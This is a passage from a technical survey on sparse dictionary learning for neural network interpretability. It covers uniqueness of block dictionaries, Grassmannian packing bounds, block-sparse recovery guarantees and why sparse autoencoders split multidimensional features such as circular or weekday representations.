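The block theorem assumes that a two-dimensional feature takes every value in the plane. A circular feature, such as an idealised time of day, takes only values at a fixed distance from the origin. The Ramsey step does not work on such data because it needs a large grid of coefficient values, and a circle contains no grid larger than two by two.

The counting argument works for circular features because it needs only linearly independent samples, and any two points on a circle centred at the origin are independent unless they are opposite each other. If several circular features are active at once and their angles vary freely, randomly drawn codes are in general position with probability one. Garfinkle and Hillar construct suitable codes from successive powers of fixed numbers, and these codes lie along a curve. Data on a circle can therefore determine the circle's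 plane. The theorem of Nelson and colleagues, however, excludes the circle because it requires the coefficients on each support to fill a region of positive volume.

Seven discrete weekdays are a harder case because they supply only seven directions, however many activations we collect. The plane may still be identifiable. Suppose one feature is active at a time and each of the $G$ features has seven states in its own plane. Any rival set of $G$ planes must then cover all $7G$ directions. If the true planes are in general position, any other plane contains at most two of these directions, so only the true planes can cover them all.

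This argument relies on knowing that $b=2$. If blocks can be one-dimensional, seven single atoms represent the weekdays just as accurately, and each day uses one active atom instead of a two-dimensional block.

Recovering the plane also does not determine whether it holds one circular feature or several correlated one-dimensional features. Shi and colleagues point out that such correlated features can form a circle when a network compresses them into a layer.

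### Unequal and unknown sizes

*Blind Compressed Sensing Over a Structured Union of Subspaces* (Silva, Chen and colleagues, 2011) appears to contain the only published uniqueness theorem for blocks of unequal and unknown size, and the theorem allows only one active block per signal. In blind compressed sensing, the analyst doesn't know the dictionary and sees only some linear measurements of each signal, such as an image patch with missing pixels.

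The proof finds the block sizes by testing ranks. The search starts with pairs of signals that lie on one line, then moves to triples that lie in one plane, and so on, removing signals already assigned. With three generic activations from each of the three planes in four dimensions, none of the 36 pairs has rank 1, and exactly three of the 84 triples have rank 2. Those triples identify the planes, even though this dictionary violates the theorem's spark condition. A block of dimension $b_g$ needs only $b_g+1$ fully observed signals, but the search is impractical for large samples. It would also classify each of the seven weekdays as a separate line, a case the theorem excludes by requiring varied coefficients within each block.

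When measurements are incomplete, the theorem requires them to differ across signals and together cover the whole space. If the same matrix $A$ measures every signal, two dictionaries with $AV=AV'$ produce identical data. Superposition resembles this case if we think of a layer as compressing a larger feature space with one fixed matrix. At best, we can then recover the subspaces as they appear in the layer, but not their arrangement before compression.

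No published theorem seems to cover unequal blocks when several are active, but a short argument suggests that unequal sizes alone do not prevent uniqueness. Suppose the rival dictionary has the same list of block sizes as the true one, and every combination of $s$ blocks occurs with all its codes. The true combinations with the largest total dimension fit only into the rival's largest combinations, so these match one to one. A smaller true combination cannot lie inside a span already matched, because that would violate block RIP, so it must match a rival combination of its own dimension. Once all combinations are matched, each block can be identified by comparing which combinations contain it.

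The argument fails if the list of sizes is unknown. Take three planes that together span six dimensions, with two active at a time. A rival dictionary could have three four-dimensional blocks, one for each pair of planes. It reconstructs every activation with one active block instead of two, using the same number of active dimensions. Elhamifar and Vidal require, for known dictionaries, that subspaces meet only at the origin. This requirement would exclude the rival dictionary because its blocks overlap, but it would not exclude a dictionary that merges two planes that always occur together.

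## How many low-dimensional subspaces fit in one activation space?

The block uniqueness theorem fails if two subspaces share a line, because an activation on that line could belong to either feature. Mutually orthogonal subspaces would be safest, but a $d$-dimensional space fits at most $d/b$ of them if each has dimension $b$. For $d=768$ and $b=6$, the limit is 128, so a layer that stores more six-dimensional features than that must use some subspaces that are not orthogonal to each other.

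### The angles between two subspaces

Two lines through the origin form one angle, but two $b$-dimensional subspaces form $b$ principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. The second is the smallest such angle among vectors orthogonal to the first pair, and so on. The cosines of these angles are the singular values of $V_g^{\top}V_h$ (Dhillon, Heath and colleagues, 2007, *Constructing Packings in Grassmannian Manifolds via Alternating Projection*), so the angles do not depend on the basis chosen within each block. For the three planes in four dimensions, $V_1^{\top}V_2=\tfrac12I$, so both angles between the first two planes are 60°.

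There are two common ways to reduce these angles to one number. Calderbank, Thompson and Xie (2013), in *On Block Coherence of Frames*, use the largest cosine, and call its maximum over all pairs the worst-case block coherence. (Some authors divide this by $b$.) Conway, Hardin and Sloane (1996), in *Packing Lines, Planes, etc*, use all the angles. If $P_g=V_gV_g^{\top}$ is the matrix that projects onto subspace $g$, their chordal distance is given by

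$$d_c^2=\sum_{i=1}^{b}\sin^2\theta_i=b-\operatorname{tr}(P_gP_h)=\tfrac12\|P_g-P_h\|^2 .$$

The trace, called the total overlap below, is the sum of the squared cosines. A Grassmannian packing arranges subspaces so that the smallest distance between any two is as large as possible.

The best packing depends on which distance is used. For three planes in four dimensions, the best packing by chordal distance has two 60° angles between every pair, as in the test case. Conway and colleagues also tried the geodesic distance, the square root of $\sum\theta_i^2$, for which the best packing has angles of 30° and 90°. This raises the largest cosine from 0.5 to 0.87.

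Pairs of planes at the same chordal distance can also differ in whether they share a direction. Conway and colleagues found an optimal packing of 18 planes in four dimensions that includes one plane spanned by $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,-1)$ and another spanned by $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(1,-1,0,0)$. These two planes share a line and are otherwise orthogonal, so their squared cosines are 1 and 0. Other pairs in the packing meet at two 45° angles, with squared cosines of ½ and ½. The squared cosines sum to 1 in both cases, so the chordal distance is the same, but only the first pair makes some activations ambiguous.

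### The simplex bound

However we arrange the subspaces, their average overlap cannot fall below a certain value. To find it, add up the projectors of all $G$ subspaces, $S=\sum_gP_g$. Each projector has trace $b$, so $\operatorname{tr}S=Gb$. Since $S$ has $d$ eigenvalues with this sum, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal:

$$\operatorname{tr}S^2\;\ge\;\frac{(Gb)^2}{d}.$$

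Expanding the square gives $\operatorname{tr}S^2=Gb+\sum_{g\ne h}\operatorname{tr}(P_gP_h)$, because $P_g^2=P_g$. There are $G(G-1)$ ordered pairs, so the average total overlap satisfies

$$\operatorname{average}\,\operatorname{tr}(P_gP_h)\;\ge\;\frac{b\,(Gb-d)}{d\,(G-1)} .$$

Conway and colleagues derived the equivalent limit on chordal distance by treating the projectors as points on a sphere. When an arrangement reaches this limit, its points form a regular simplex, so the limit is called the simplex bound.

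At least one pair has a total overlap no smaller than the average, and its largest squared cosine is at least the total divided by $b$. Some pair therefore has a largest cosine of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{Gb-d}{d\,(G-1)}} .$$

For $b=1$ this is the Welch bound on the coherence of single directions. The three planes reach the general bound, since $\sqrt{2/8}=\tfrac12$. They are an instance of a construction that Calderbank and colleagues describe. It starts with lines that all meet at the same angle and whose projectors add up to a multiple of the identity, then multiplies each entry of their direction vectors by a $b\times b$ orthogonal matrix. The test case starts with three lines in a plane, 60° apart. Sets of lines with both properties exist only for certain dimensions and numbers of lines.

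### Fusion frames

The sum $S$ also appears in the theory of fusion frames, which Casazza and Kutyniok introduced in 2004. *Frames of subspaces and operators* (2007) restates their definition for subspaces with weights. With equal weights, subspaces form a fusion frame if there are positive constants $A$ and $B$ such that, for every $x$,

$$A\|x\|^2\;\le\;\sum_{g}\|P_gx\|^2\;\le\;B\|x\|^2 .$$

*Fusion Frames and Distributed Processing* discusses ordinary frames, which consist of single vectors, as a special case of fusion frames. In the usual applications, such as sensor networks, every subspace receives a projection of the same signal, and the redundancy protects against lost components. An activation is instead a sum of contributions from a few subspaces, but the geometry is the same.

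A fusion frame is tight if $A=B$, which means that $S$ is a multiple of the identity and the average overlap equals the simplex bound. A tight fusion frame can still contain identical or nearly identical subspaces. For example, if two orthogonal planes in four dimensions are each listed twice, the projectors add up to $2I$ and the average overlap over the six pairs is ⅔, the minimum for four planes, but two of the pairs consist of identical planes. A dictionary with thousands of blocks has millions of pairs, so a few nearly coincident blocks would barely change the average.

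### The bound for 4,096 blocks

Take $G=4{,}096$ blocks with $b=6$ and $d=768$, the size of a block dictionary trained on GPT-2. The blocks have 24,576 atoms in total, and the average total overlap is at least

$$\frac{6\,(24{,}576-768)}{768\times4{,}095}\approx0.045 .$$

Some pair therefore has a largest cosine of at least 0.087, which corresponds to an angle of 85°. For 24,576 single directions, the bound is 0.036, or 88°.

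The blocks look worse here only because the largest cosine between two subspaces is measured between their most similar directions. Dividing 0.045 by the 36 pairs of atoms between two blocks gives an average squared inner product of at least 0.00126, the same as for the single directions. So grouping atoms into orthonormal blocks need not increase the interference between individual atoms.

The bound also hardly grows with the number of blocks. As $G$ increases, it approaches $\sqrt{b/d}$, which is 0.088 here. But an arrangement can reach the bound on the largest cosine only if it has at most $\tfrac12d(d+1)-\tfrac12b(b+1)+1$ subspaces, or 295,276 at this size, according to a result of Lemmens and Seidel that Dhillon and colleagues cite. Dhillon and colleagues add that Lemmens and Seidel did not believe this limit was sharp.

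### How many fit at a fixed tolerance?

If we fix the largest cosine $\delta$ that we are willing to accept, the number of subspaces depends strongly on whether $\delta$ is above or below $\sqrt{b/d}$. Below it, the simplex bound can be solved for $G$:

$$G\;\le\;\frac{d\,(1-\delta^2)}{b-d\delta^2} .$$

With $\delta=0.05$, at most 187 six-dimensional subspaces fit in 768 dimensions, compared with 128 when no overlap is allowed. Once $\delta$ exceeds $\sqrt{b/d}$, the simplex bound no longer limits the number of subspaces. For any fixed positive $\delta$, the number that fit grows exponentially with $d$.

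Engels and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind. They start from a known result, that about $e^{Cd\delta_0^2}$ unit vectors fit in $d$ dimensions with all inner products at most $\delta_0$ in size, where $C$ is a constant. They then divide the vectors into batches of $b$ and use the span of each batch as a subspace. The small overlaps between atoms can add up, so the largest cosine between two spans may be as high as $b\delta_0/(1-b\delta_0)$. Keeping it below $\delta$ requires $\delta_0$ to be roughly $\delta/b$, which gives about

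$$\frac1b\,e^{C'd\delta^2/b^2}$$

subspaces. In the other direction, taking one unit vector from each subspace shows that there cannot be more subspaces than nearly orthogonal vectors. The exponent is therefore at most of order $d\delta^2\log(1/\delta)$.

Engels and colleagues point out that there is a large gap between their two bounds. If the lower one were close to the truth, they argue, a network would have a strong incentive to give each feature as few dimensions as possible. But results on chordal distance show that the factor $1/b^2$ is too pessimistic when $b$ is fixed and $d$ is large. Barg and Nogin, in *A Bound on Grassmannian Codes*, cite an earlier lower bound of about $(\sqrt b/d_c)^{bd}$ subspaces with pairwise chordal distance at least $d_c$. If we require the total overlap of every pair to be at most $\delta^2$, no single cosine can exceed $\delta$. Substituting $d_c^2=b-\delta^2$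 then gives

$$\Big(1-\frac{\delta^2}{b}\Big)^{-bd/2}\;\ge\;e^{d\delta^2/2},$$

up to factors that grow more slowly than exponentially in $d$. The block size no longer reduces the exponent.

Those slower factors still matter at realistic sizes. To estimate them, we can choose subspaces one at a time, skipping any whose largest cosine with an earlier choice exceeds $\delta$. If each choice rules out a share $p$ of all possible subspaces, we can make at least $1/p$ choices. For $\delta=0.3$ and $d=768$, the distribution of random subspaces gives $p\approx10^{-9}$ when $b=6$ and $p\approx2\times10^{-17}$ when $b=1$.

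| Largest cosine allowed | Six-dimensional subspaces in 768 dimensions | Single directions in 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 768 |
| 0.05 | at most 187 | no limit from the simplex bound |
| 0.08 | at most 703 | no limit from the simplex bound |
| 0.3 | at least about $10^9$ | at least about $5\times10^{16}$ |

Six-dimensional features reduce capacity, but at a tolerance of 0.3 the space can still hold far more of them than any dictionary trained so far contains. The exact capacity is unknown. Barg and Nogin improved the upper bound for chordal distance, but if each pair of subspaces may have an average squared cosine of up to 1%, the upper bound's exponent is still about ten times the lower bound's.

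### Random subspaces come close

Random subspaces already do well, so nobody has to design such an arrangement. Bodmann (2013) proves in *Random Fusion Frames Are Nearly Equiangular and Tight* that, with high probability, their projectors sum to nearly a multiple of the identity and all pairs have nearly the same total overlap. The guarantee is strongest when $b$ is large but much smaller than $d$, and $d$ is much smaller than $Gb$.

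Two random subspaces have an expected total overlap of $b^2/d$. For the 4,096 blocks, this is 0.047, which is 3% above the minimum of 0.045. The largest cosine varies much more from pair to pair, because $V_g^{\top}V_h$ is roughly a $6\times6$ matrix of independent Gaussian entries with variance $1/768$. Its largest singular value is typically about 0.15, but the worst of the 8.4 million pairs would have a largest cosine of about 0.28, roughly three times its lower bound.

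Among 24,576 random single directions, the largest cosine between any pair would be about 0.21, six times the lower bound. Random blocks are therefore closer to their optimum than random directions are to theirs. In a related result, Calderbank and colleagues prove that the worst-case block coherence of random subspaces is at most a small multiple of the optimum when the dimensions grow in proportion.

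### Do these limits matter in a trained network?

A network with a few thousand multidimensional features per layer is unlikely to run out of room to store them. The limit on how many can be active at the same time is tighter. Fel and colleagues expect training to keep the subspaces of co-active features nearly independent, which requires the number of active blocks times their dimension $b$ to be at most $d$. At $d=768$, that allows up to 128 six-dimensional blocks, although overlap between subspaces can make recovery fail well below that number.

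Packing bounds also don't predict which arrangement training will find. Good packings are hard to compute even when they are the explicit goal. Dhillon and colleagues' algorithm often needs up to 5,000 iterations, and they warn that it may perform poorly in high dimensions or with many subspaces. A network is instead trained to predict well, so small overlaps between subspaces are useful only as far as they improve its predictions.

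The clearest evidence that the two goals differ comes from a toy model. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained autoencoders to compress lists of the words present in passages of Wikipedia text. Each of the 10,000 most frequent words, apart from common function words, was a feature with value 1 if it appeared in the passage and 0 otherwise. The autoencoder assigned a direction $w_i$ to each word in a space of a few hundred to a thousand dimensions, and reconstructed the word's value as

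$$\hat f_i=\max\Big(0,\;\|w_i\|^2f_i+\sum_{j\ne i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j+r_i\Big),$$

where $r_i$ is a learned offset. The sum over the other words is interference. In earlier toy models, where features were sparse and mostly uncorrelated, training kept the overlaps small or negative.

With real text, the autoencoders instead placed related words close together. At 200 dimensions, the word directions clustered by topic and type. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The twelve months formed a circle, with seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" near the months in which they are most common.

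Overlap can help here because "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, so interference from one word helps reconstruct the other. If the data lie exactly in an $m$-dimensional subspace, a linear autoencoder with $m$ dimensions can reconstruct every feature perfectly, and the interference on feature $i$ equals $(1-\|w_i\|^2)f_i$. For twelve features spaced evenly around a circle, $\|w_i\|^2=\tfrac16$, so the other eleven features supply five sixths of each reconstructed value.

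This solution also needs smaller weights. Suppressing interference requires directions of length about 1, so 10,000 words need a total squared weight of about 10,000. Projecting onto the 1,000 most important dimensions of the data needs only 1,000, which is why weight decay favours clusters.

The best arrangement also depends on how many dimensions are available. Prieto and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on twelve features with circular correlations. With fewer than six dimensions, it arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it put them in opposite pairs, so that each feature's effect on its partner was negative and the cutoff at zero could remove it. With twelve, every feature had its own orthogonal direction.

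These results seem to contradict the expectation that co-active features avoid overlap, but they concern a different kind of feature. Each word has a single direction that encodes only whether the word is present, and related words help to predict that. Two multidimensional features can occur together while their values vary independently, as with the weekday and hour of an appointment. Overlap between their subspaces would then mix up the two values without helping to predict either. One would expect a network to separate such features and cluster those that predict each other, but the word model does not test whether independent features are separated.

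Evidence from language models does not settle the question either. Engels and colleagues looked for multidimensional features by clustering the atoms of a sparse autoencoder, and separated atoms whose cosine similarity was below a threshold. Atoms from different clusters therefore overlap little by construction, so the method cannot show whether the model's features overlap. Bhalla and colleagues plotted activations from Llama-3.1-8B for ages, temperatures, days and colours, and found a curved shape for each. The plots show the shape of each feature but not the angles between the features' subspaces. A direct test would measure the principal angles between many multidimensional features of one model and compare them with how often the features occur together, but nobody appears to have published one.

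## With a known dictionary, how many groups can be active before recovery fails?

If we know the correct dictionary and its true blocks, we still have to find which blocks are active in each activation and their coordinates. With 4,096 six-dimensional blocks in 768 dimensions, every code with up to 64 active blocks can be unique, but the simplest guarantees for efficient algorithms cover at most six active blocks.

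### The counting limit

Codes with $s$ active blocks are all unique only if no non-zero code with up to $2s$ active blocks maps to zero. But $2s$ blocks have $2sb$ columns, and more than $d$ columns in $d$ dimensions are always linearly dependent, so we need

$$2sb\le d .$$

For $d=768$ this allows 64 six-dimensional blocks or 384 single atoms. Blocks in general position reach the limit.

For the three planes in four dimensions, the limit is one active plane. Any two of the planes span the whole space, so when two are active, each of the three pairs can produce the activation. For example, because $V_3=V_2-V_1$, the codes $(z_1,z_2,0)$ and $(0,\,z_1+z_2,\,-z_1)$ give the same $x$.

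Staying within the limit makes every possible code unique, including very unlikely ones. If we accept a set of exceptions with probability zero, $sb<d$ is enough for blocks in general position, so 127 six-dimensional blocks can be active. Two active planes in four dimensions fail even this weaker condition, since $sb=d$. A unique code can still be too hard to compute, because there are about $10^{54}$ ways to choose 20 active blocks from 4,096.

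### Two ways to find the active blocks

The group lasso avoids this search by penalising the lengths of the block codes. A simple solver updates the blocks in turn. For each block, it subtracts the other blocks' current contributions from $x$, projects the remainder onto the block's subspace, and shrinks the projection. The objective is convex, and repeating the cycle converges to its minimum. For noiseless data, *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces* (Eldar and Mishali, 2008) minimises $\sum_g\|z_g\|$ over all codes with $Vz=x$.

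When only plane 1 of the three is active, the codes that produce $x$ are $(z_1+c,\,-c,\,c)$ for any two-dimensional vector $c$. Their penalty is $\|z_1+c\|+2\|c\|$, which is at least $\|z_1\|+\|c\|$. The true code, with $c=0$, is therefore the only minimum.

If planes 1 and 2 are active, the penalty becomes $\|z_1+c\|+\|z_2-c\|+\|c\|$. This is the sum of the distances from $c$ to $-z_1$, $z_2$ and $0$, and it is smallest at the geometric median of the triangle they form. The median lies at the corner $0$ only if the angle there is at least 120°, which means $z_1$ and $z_2$ point within 60° of each other. If their directions are random, the group lasso returns the true code a third of the time. Otherwise it returns a different pair of planes or activates all three.

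Block orthogonal matching pursuit builds up the support one block at a time:

1. Set the residual $r$ to $x$.
2. Select the block with the longest projection $\|V_g^{\top}r\|$.
3. Refit the coordinates of all selected blocks to $x$ by least squares.
4. Set $r$ to what remains of $x$, and return to step 2 until $r$ is zero or as small as the noise.

If only plane 1 is active, the projection onto plane 1 has length $\|z_1\|$ and the projections onto the other two planes each have length $\tfrac12\|z_1\|$. The algorithm selects plane 1, and the residual is zero after one step.

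### Guarantees from coherence

Let $\mu$ be the largest cosine between unit vectors from two different blocks. Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei (2009), in *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals*, proved that for orthonormal blocks both algorithms recover every code with $s$ active blocks if

$$s<\tfrac12\Big(1+\frac1\mu\Big).$$

Their own block coherence is $\mu/b$, so the formula looks different in their notation.

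To prove this for the pursuit, suppose the residual is a combination of the $s$ active blocks, and let $\ell$ be the length of the longest block code in it. The projection onto that block has length at least $\ell-(s-1)\mu\ell$, because each of the other $s-1$ blocks can cancel at most $\mu\ell$. The projection onto an inactive block has length at most $s\mu\ell$. The pursuit therefore selects an active block whenever $(2s-1)\mu<1$, the condition above. The refit makes the new residual orthogonal to all selected blocks, so the pursuit never selects a block twice and finishes within $s$ steps.

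Since $\mu=\tfrac12$ for the three planes, the condition allows one active plane, which is also the counting limit. In high dimensions, the condition guarantees recovery only for far fewer active groups than the counting limit allows. Even if packings exist that reach the simplex bound, with $\mu=0.087$ for the 4,096 blocks and 0.036 for 24,576 single atoms, the guarantee covers only 6 blocks or 14 atoms. In random dictionaries, $\mu$ is about 0.28 for blocks and 0.21 for single atoms, and the guarantee covers only two blocks or two atoms.

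Trained dictionaries use far more active groups. On GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi keep 20 blocks active per token in their block dictionary and 120 latents in the flat SAEs they compare it with. They assume the coherence condition in their theoretical model of activations. With 20 active features, the condition requires $\mu<1/39$, and the simplex bound allows at most 139 six-dimensional subspaces in 768 dimensions to be that far apart. The assumption therefore can't hold if GPT-2 has thousands of such features and activates 20 at a time.

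Elhamifar and Vidal prove that a version of the group lasso succeeds under a less demanding condition, $\zeta_s+\zeta_{s-1}<1$, where $\zeta_s$ is the largest total overlap between one subspace and $s$ others. This condition helps when large overlaps are rare. For example, if every block overlaps one other block by 0.4 and the rest by 0.05, the condition on $\mu$ allows one active block and the condition on $\zeta$ allows three.

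### Guarantees from block RIP

Block RIP applies to all the blocks that two codes might use together, while coherence compares only two blocks at a time. Eldar and Mishali's main theorem guarantees that the group lasso recovers every $s$-block code if the dictionary satisfies block RIP for $2s$ blocks with a constant $\delta$ below $\sqrt2-1\approx0.41$. The three planes have $\delta=\tfrac12$ for two blocks, so the theorem doesn't apply even when only one plane is active, although the group lasso still recovers the code. The block RIP condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary, like the coherence conditions.

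The theorem has a noisy version. If the noise has length at most $\varepsilon$ and the true code has exactly $s$ active blocks, the error in the code is at most

$$\frac{4\sqrt{1+\delta}}{1-(1+\sqrt2)\,\delta}\;\varepsilon .$$

For $\delta=0.2$ this bound is about $8.5\,\varepsilon$. Suppose the noise accounts for 11% of an activation's squared length, about the share of variance that a typical GPT-2 SAE leaves unexplained. The bound is then 2.8 times the activation's length. A code of all zeros would have a smaller error, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful at this noise level.

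### Typical codes are easier than the worst case

The coherence proof assumes that every active block interferes as strongly as possible and in the same direction. If 20 blocks with codes of length 1 are active, their interference on an inactive block could reach $20\times0.087=1.7$ even in the best possible packing. In a random dictionary, the contributions mostly cancel and typically total about 0.4.

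Eldar and Mishali estimate how many dimensions a random dictionary needs for block RIP. Up to constants, the number is

$$s\ln\frac Gs+sb .$$

The first term accounts for finding the active blocks and the second for recovering their coordinates. By this formula, 20 active blocks out of 4,096, each six-dimensional, need about 226 dimensions, while 120 active single atoms out of 24,576 need about 759. The second term is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the blocks having fewer possible supports. With the bound's large constants included, the requirements rise to about 13,000 dimensions for the blocks and 27,000 for the atoms, so the bound does not show that either code is recoverable in 768 dimensions.

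For Gaussian random dictionaries, convex geometry locates the failure point much more precisely. Let $g$ be a standard Gaussian vector in $b$ dimensions. In large noiseless problems, the group lasso almost always recovers a given code if $d$ is somewhat above

$$\min_{\tau\ge0}\Big[s\,(b+\tau^2)+(G-s)\,\mathbb E\max(0,\|g\|-\tau)^2\Big]$$

and almost always fails if $d$ is somewhat below it. For 20 six-dimensional blocks this comes to about 414 dimensions. For 120 atoms it is about 854, or 740 if we know that the coefficients are non-negative, as in an SAE.

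| Limit for $d=768$ | Six-dimensional blocks (of 4,096) | Single atoms (of 24,576) |
|---|---|---|
| Every code unique | 64 | 384 |
| Coherence guarantee, best conceivable packing | 6 | 14 |
| Coherence guarantee, random dictionary | 2 | 2 |
| Typical code, random dictionary, convex recovery | about 40 | about 105, or 125 if non-negative |
| Active in the GPT-2 dictionaries of Dalili and Mahdavi | 20 | 120 |

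By this estimate, an optimiser should easily recover 20 active blocks, while 120 active latents are close to the limit. The estimate is optimistic in both cases because real activations are noisy. Features that occur together may also have more similar subspaces than random features do, in which case their interference would not cancel.

### What known groups buy, and what a wrong grouping costs

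Knowing the groups reduces the number of possible supports from about $10^{328}$ for 120 free atoms to about $10^{54}$ for 20 blocks. It also allows more coefficients to be active. The 40 blocks in the table have 240 coordinates, more than twice the 105 coefficients of the ordinary lasso.

Simulations show an effect in the same direction. Eldar and colleagues drew random dictionaries of 400 atoms in 40 dimensions, divided into blocks of four. Block pursuit recovered codes much more reliably than ordinary pursuit. Making each block orthonormal first helped a little more, and block pursuit then clearly outperformed the group lasso. If the blocks are not orthonormal, the choice of penalty also matters. In simulations with 40 four-dimensional subspaces of a 100-dimensional space, Elhamifar and Vidal got lower errors by penalising each block's contribution $\|V_gz_g\|$ than by penalising its coefficients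 $\|z_g\|$.

Eldar and Mishali give an example with three two-column blocks in four dimensions, like the three planes, where two of the blocks are active. The group lasso finds the true code and the ordinary lasso does not. Every pair of blocks spans the whole space, so each of the other two pairs also gives a code that fits, though they incorrectly describe the true code as the only block-sparse one that does. The group lasso succeeds because the true code happens to have the smallest total length.

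With a wrong grouping, these advantages become disadvantages. Suppose 20 true blocks are active, but we group the 24,576 atoms into blocks of six at random. The 120 active atoms then fall into about 119 blocks, which have about 711 dimensions between them. Those 119 blocks far exceed both the limit of 64 for guaranteed uniqueness and the 40 or so that the group lasso can typically handle. The penalty also favours the wrong codes. Six coefficients of 1 add $\sqrt6\approx2.4$ to the penalty when they share a block, but 6 when they are in separate blocks.

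Smaller grouping mistakes do less harm. If two blocks have exchanged one atom each, only activations that contain one of those two features need an extra block. If every true block is merged with another that never occurs alongside it, 20 active features take up 240 dimensions instead of 120.

### Why one pass can miss the code

Both algorithms repeatedly subtract the part of the activation they have already explained. The usual amortised encoder multiplies the activation by one matrix and keeps the largest outputs, without subtracting anything. If the encoder matrix is $V^{\top}$, this is the first step of block pursuit, except that it selects all $s$ blocks at once.

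Selecting all the blocks at once makes weak features vulnerable. For the pursuit, it is enough that the strongest active block stands out, since weaker ones get their turn after the strong ones are gone. In a single pass, the weakest active block must already exceed the interference on every inactive one. The coherence argument then requires

$$(2s-1)\,\mu<\frac{\text{length of the weakest active block code}}{\text{length of the strongest}} .$$

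With $\mu=0.087$ and three active blocks, the weakest code must be at least 44% as long as the strongest.

Typical codes are again easier, but a single pass can still fail on them. In a random dictionary of 4,096 six-dimensional blocks, with 20 active and each active code of length 1, the longest projection onto an inactive block is about 0.8. That is roughly the same as the shortest projection onto an active block, so a single pass gets nearly all the blocks right. It would miss blocks with much shorter codes because of the interference. With 120 single atoms active at strength 1, only about 50 of the 120 largest projections belong to active atoms. Training the encoder would not help much, because the atoms of a random dictionary cover all directions almost evenly and no other linear map suppresses the interference much better. According to the table, an optimiser would usually find the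 whole code in both cases, if it knows that the coefficients of single atoms are non-negative.

Nelson and colleagues measured this gap on their synthetic data, in which 40 of the 4,096 random atoms are active at a time. They trained pairs of SAEs with signed coefficients and compared each pair's supports for the same input, dividing the number of atoms both SAEs used by the number at least one used. This overlap was 0.49 with the SAEs' own one-pass encoders and 0.91 when orthogonal matching pursuit computed the codes from the same learned dictionaries. The dictionaries therefore contained most of the information needed for consistent codes, but the encoders did not use it.

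Their five-step encoder closes the gap. Each step computes

$$c^{(i)}=\text{top-}k\big(S\,c^{(i-1)}+W(x-a_0)\big),$$

where top-$k$ keeps the $k$ entries largest in absolute value. The learned matrix $S$ lets each step correct for interference from the atoms selected in the previous one, much as the group lasso cycle does. In SAEs that also had a penalty on overlap between atoms, replacing the one-pass encoder with this one reduced the reconstruction error from 0.318 to 0.001 and raised the overlap between supports from 0.49 to nearly 1.

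On activations from Pythia-160M, the order was reversed. The one-pass encoders had an overlap of 0.63, while matching pursuit on the same dictionaries had only 0.40. The five-step encoder reduced the reconstruction error from 0.179 to 0.148, so extra steps can improve reconstruction on real activations, but the five-step encoder's supports agreed less between runs (0.38 against 0.53).

The learned dictionaries may not be good enough for the better algorithm to help. Nelson and colleagues note that pursuit should do at least as well as the encoder if the dictionary is well conditioned. When they penalised overlap between atoms, the agreement of the pursuit codes rose from 0.40 to 0.47. A more thorough search may also fit details of the activation that are not sparse in any dictionary, and two runs would fit those details differently. Agreement between runs is only a proxy for accuracy, because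 two encoders can make the same mistakes.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the gap for block dictionaries. Dalili and Mahdavi select the 20 blocks with the longest encoder outputs in a single pass, and they leave open whether this finds the right blocks when several features are active. Running block matching pursuit on their trained dictionary would show how often the two methods choose different blocks.

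## Why does a dictionary of single directions split a multidimensional feature?

A flat SAE can split a multidimensional feature for two reasons. First, if fewer latents can be active for a feature than it has dimensions, the reconstruction error stays low only if the dictionary has many atoms that each cover a small part of the feature. Second, the $\ell_1$ penalty favors extra atoms even when enough latents can be active, because a single atom that points directly at a value needs a smaller total coefficient than a combination of basis atoms.

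### Too few active latents

Suppose a circular feature has radius 1 and only one latent can be active for it. Each atom covers a ray because SAE coefficients are non-negative. With $N$ evenly spaced rays, the worst points on the circle are at an angle of $\pi/N$ from the nearest ray, which gives a reconstruction error of $\sin(\pi/N)$. Keeping this error below 10% takes 32 rays, and keeping it below 1% takes 315. Keeping only the root-mean-square error below 10% takes 19. With two active latents, three rays 120° apart reconstruct every point exactly.

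Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. Let a feature of dimension $b$ have length $t$, and suppose its values include every direction within some angle of a central one. If every value must lie within $\varepsilon$ of the span of at most $k$ atoms, with $k<b$ and $\varepsilon$ small enough, the dictionary needs at least

$$N\;\ge\;C\left(\frac t\varepsilon\right)^{(b-k)/k}$$

atoms, where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. The theorem allows coefficients of either sign, so an atom covers a whole line and the circle needs 16 atoms instead of 32. Once $k$ reaches $b$, a basis of $b$ atoms reconstructs the feature exactly.

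The proof compares volumes. Any $k$ atoms span at most $k$ dimensions, and the values within $\varepsilon$ of that span take up a share of the sphere proportional to at most $(\varepsilon/t)^{b-k}$. A dictionary of $N$ atoms has at most about $N^k$ such spans, and together they must cover the feature. For a six-dimensional feature that fills its whole sphere, the same argument gives these minimum dictionary sizes at 10% error:

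| Atoms active at once | Atoms needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 290,000 |
| 2 | 142 |
| 3 | 17 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 5 or 6 | 6 |

Geometry therefore causes severe splitting only when one or two active latents are devoted to a feature. The splitting also depends on how many values the feature takes. Seven exact weekday states do not fill a continuous range of directions, so the bound does not apply and seven atoms are enough.

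Dalili and Mahdavi extend the bound to activations that contain several features and noise, but only if fewer than $b$ atoms are active in the whole activation. The GPT-2 SAEs in their comparison have 120 active latents, so the extension does not apply to them. The extension also adds an interference term to the error, and this term can reach half the length of the feature when 20 features are active.

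In practice, the split depends on how many active latents each feature gets, as a synthetic experiment by Dalili and Mahdavi shows. They trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents on sums of four features, drawn from 256 features with between 1 and 16 dimensions. With 64 latents active, even four 16-dimensional features could each have a full basis. The SAE then used about two atoms per dimension: 2.0 for one-dimensional features, 8.1 for four-dimensional ones and 31.8 for 16-dimensional ones. We would expect this from non-negative coefficients, which need one atom for each end of an axis.

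With only 32 active latents, the number of atoms for 16-dimensional features rose to 647, while the number for four-dimensional features stayed at 8. Even with the extra atoms, the explained variance inside the 16-dimensional subspaces fell from 93% to 47%.

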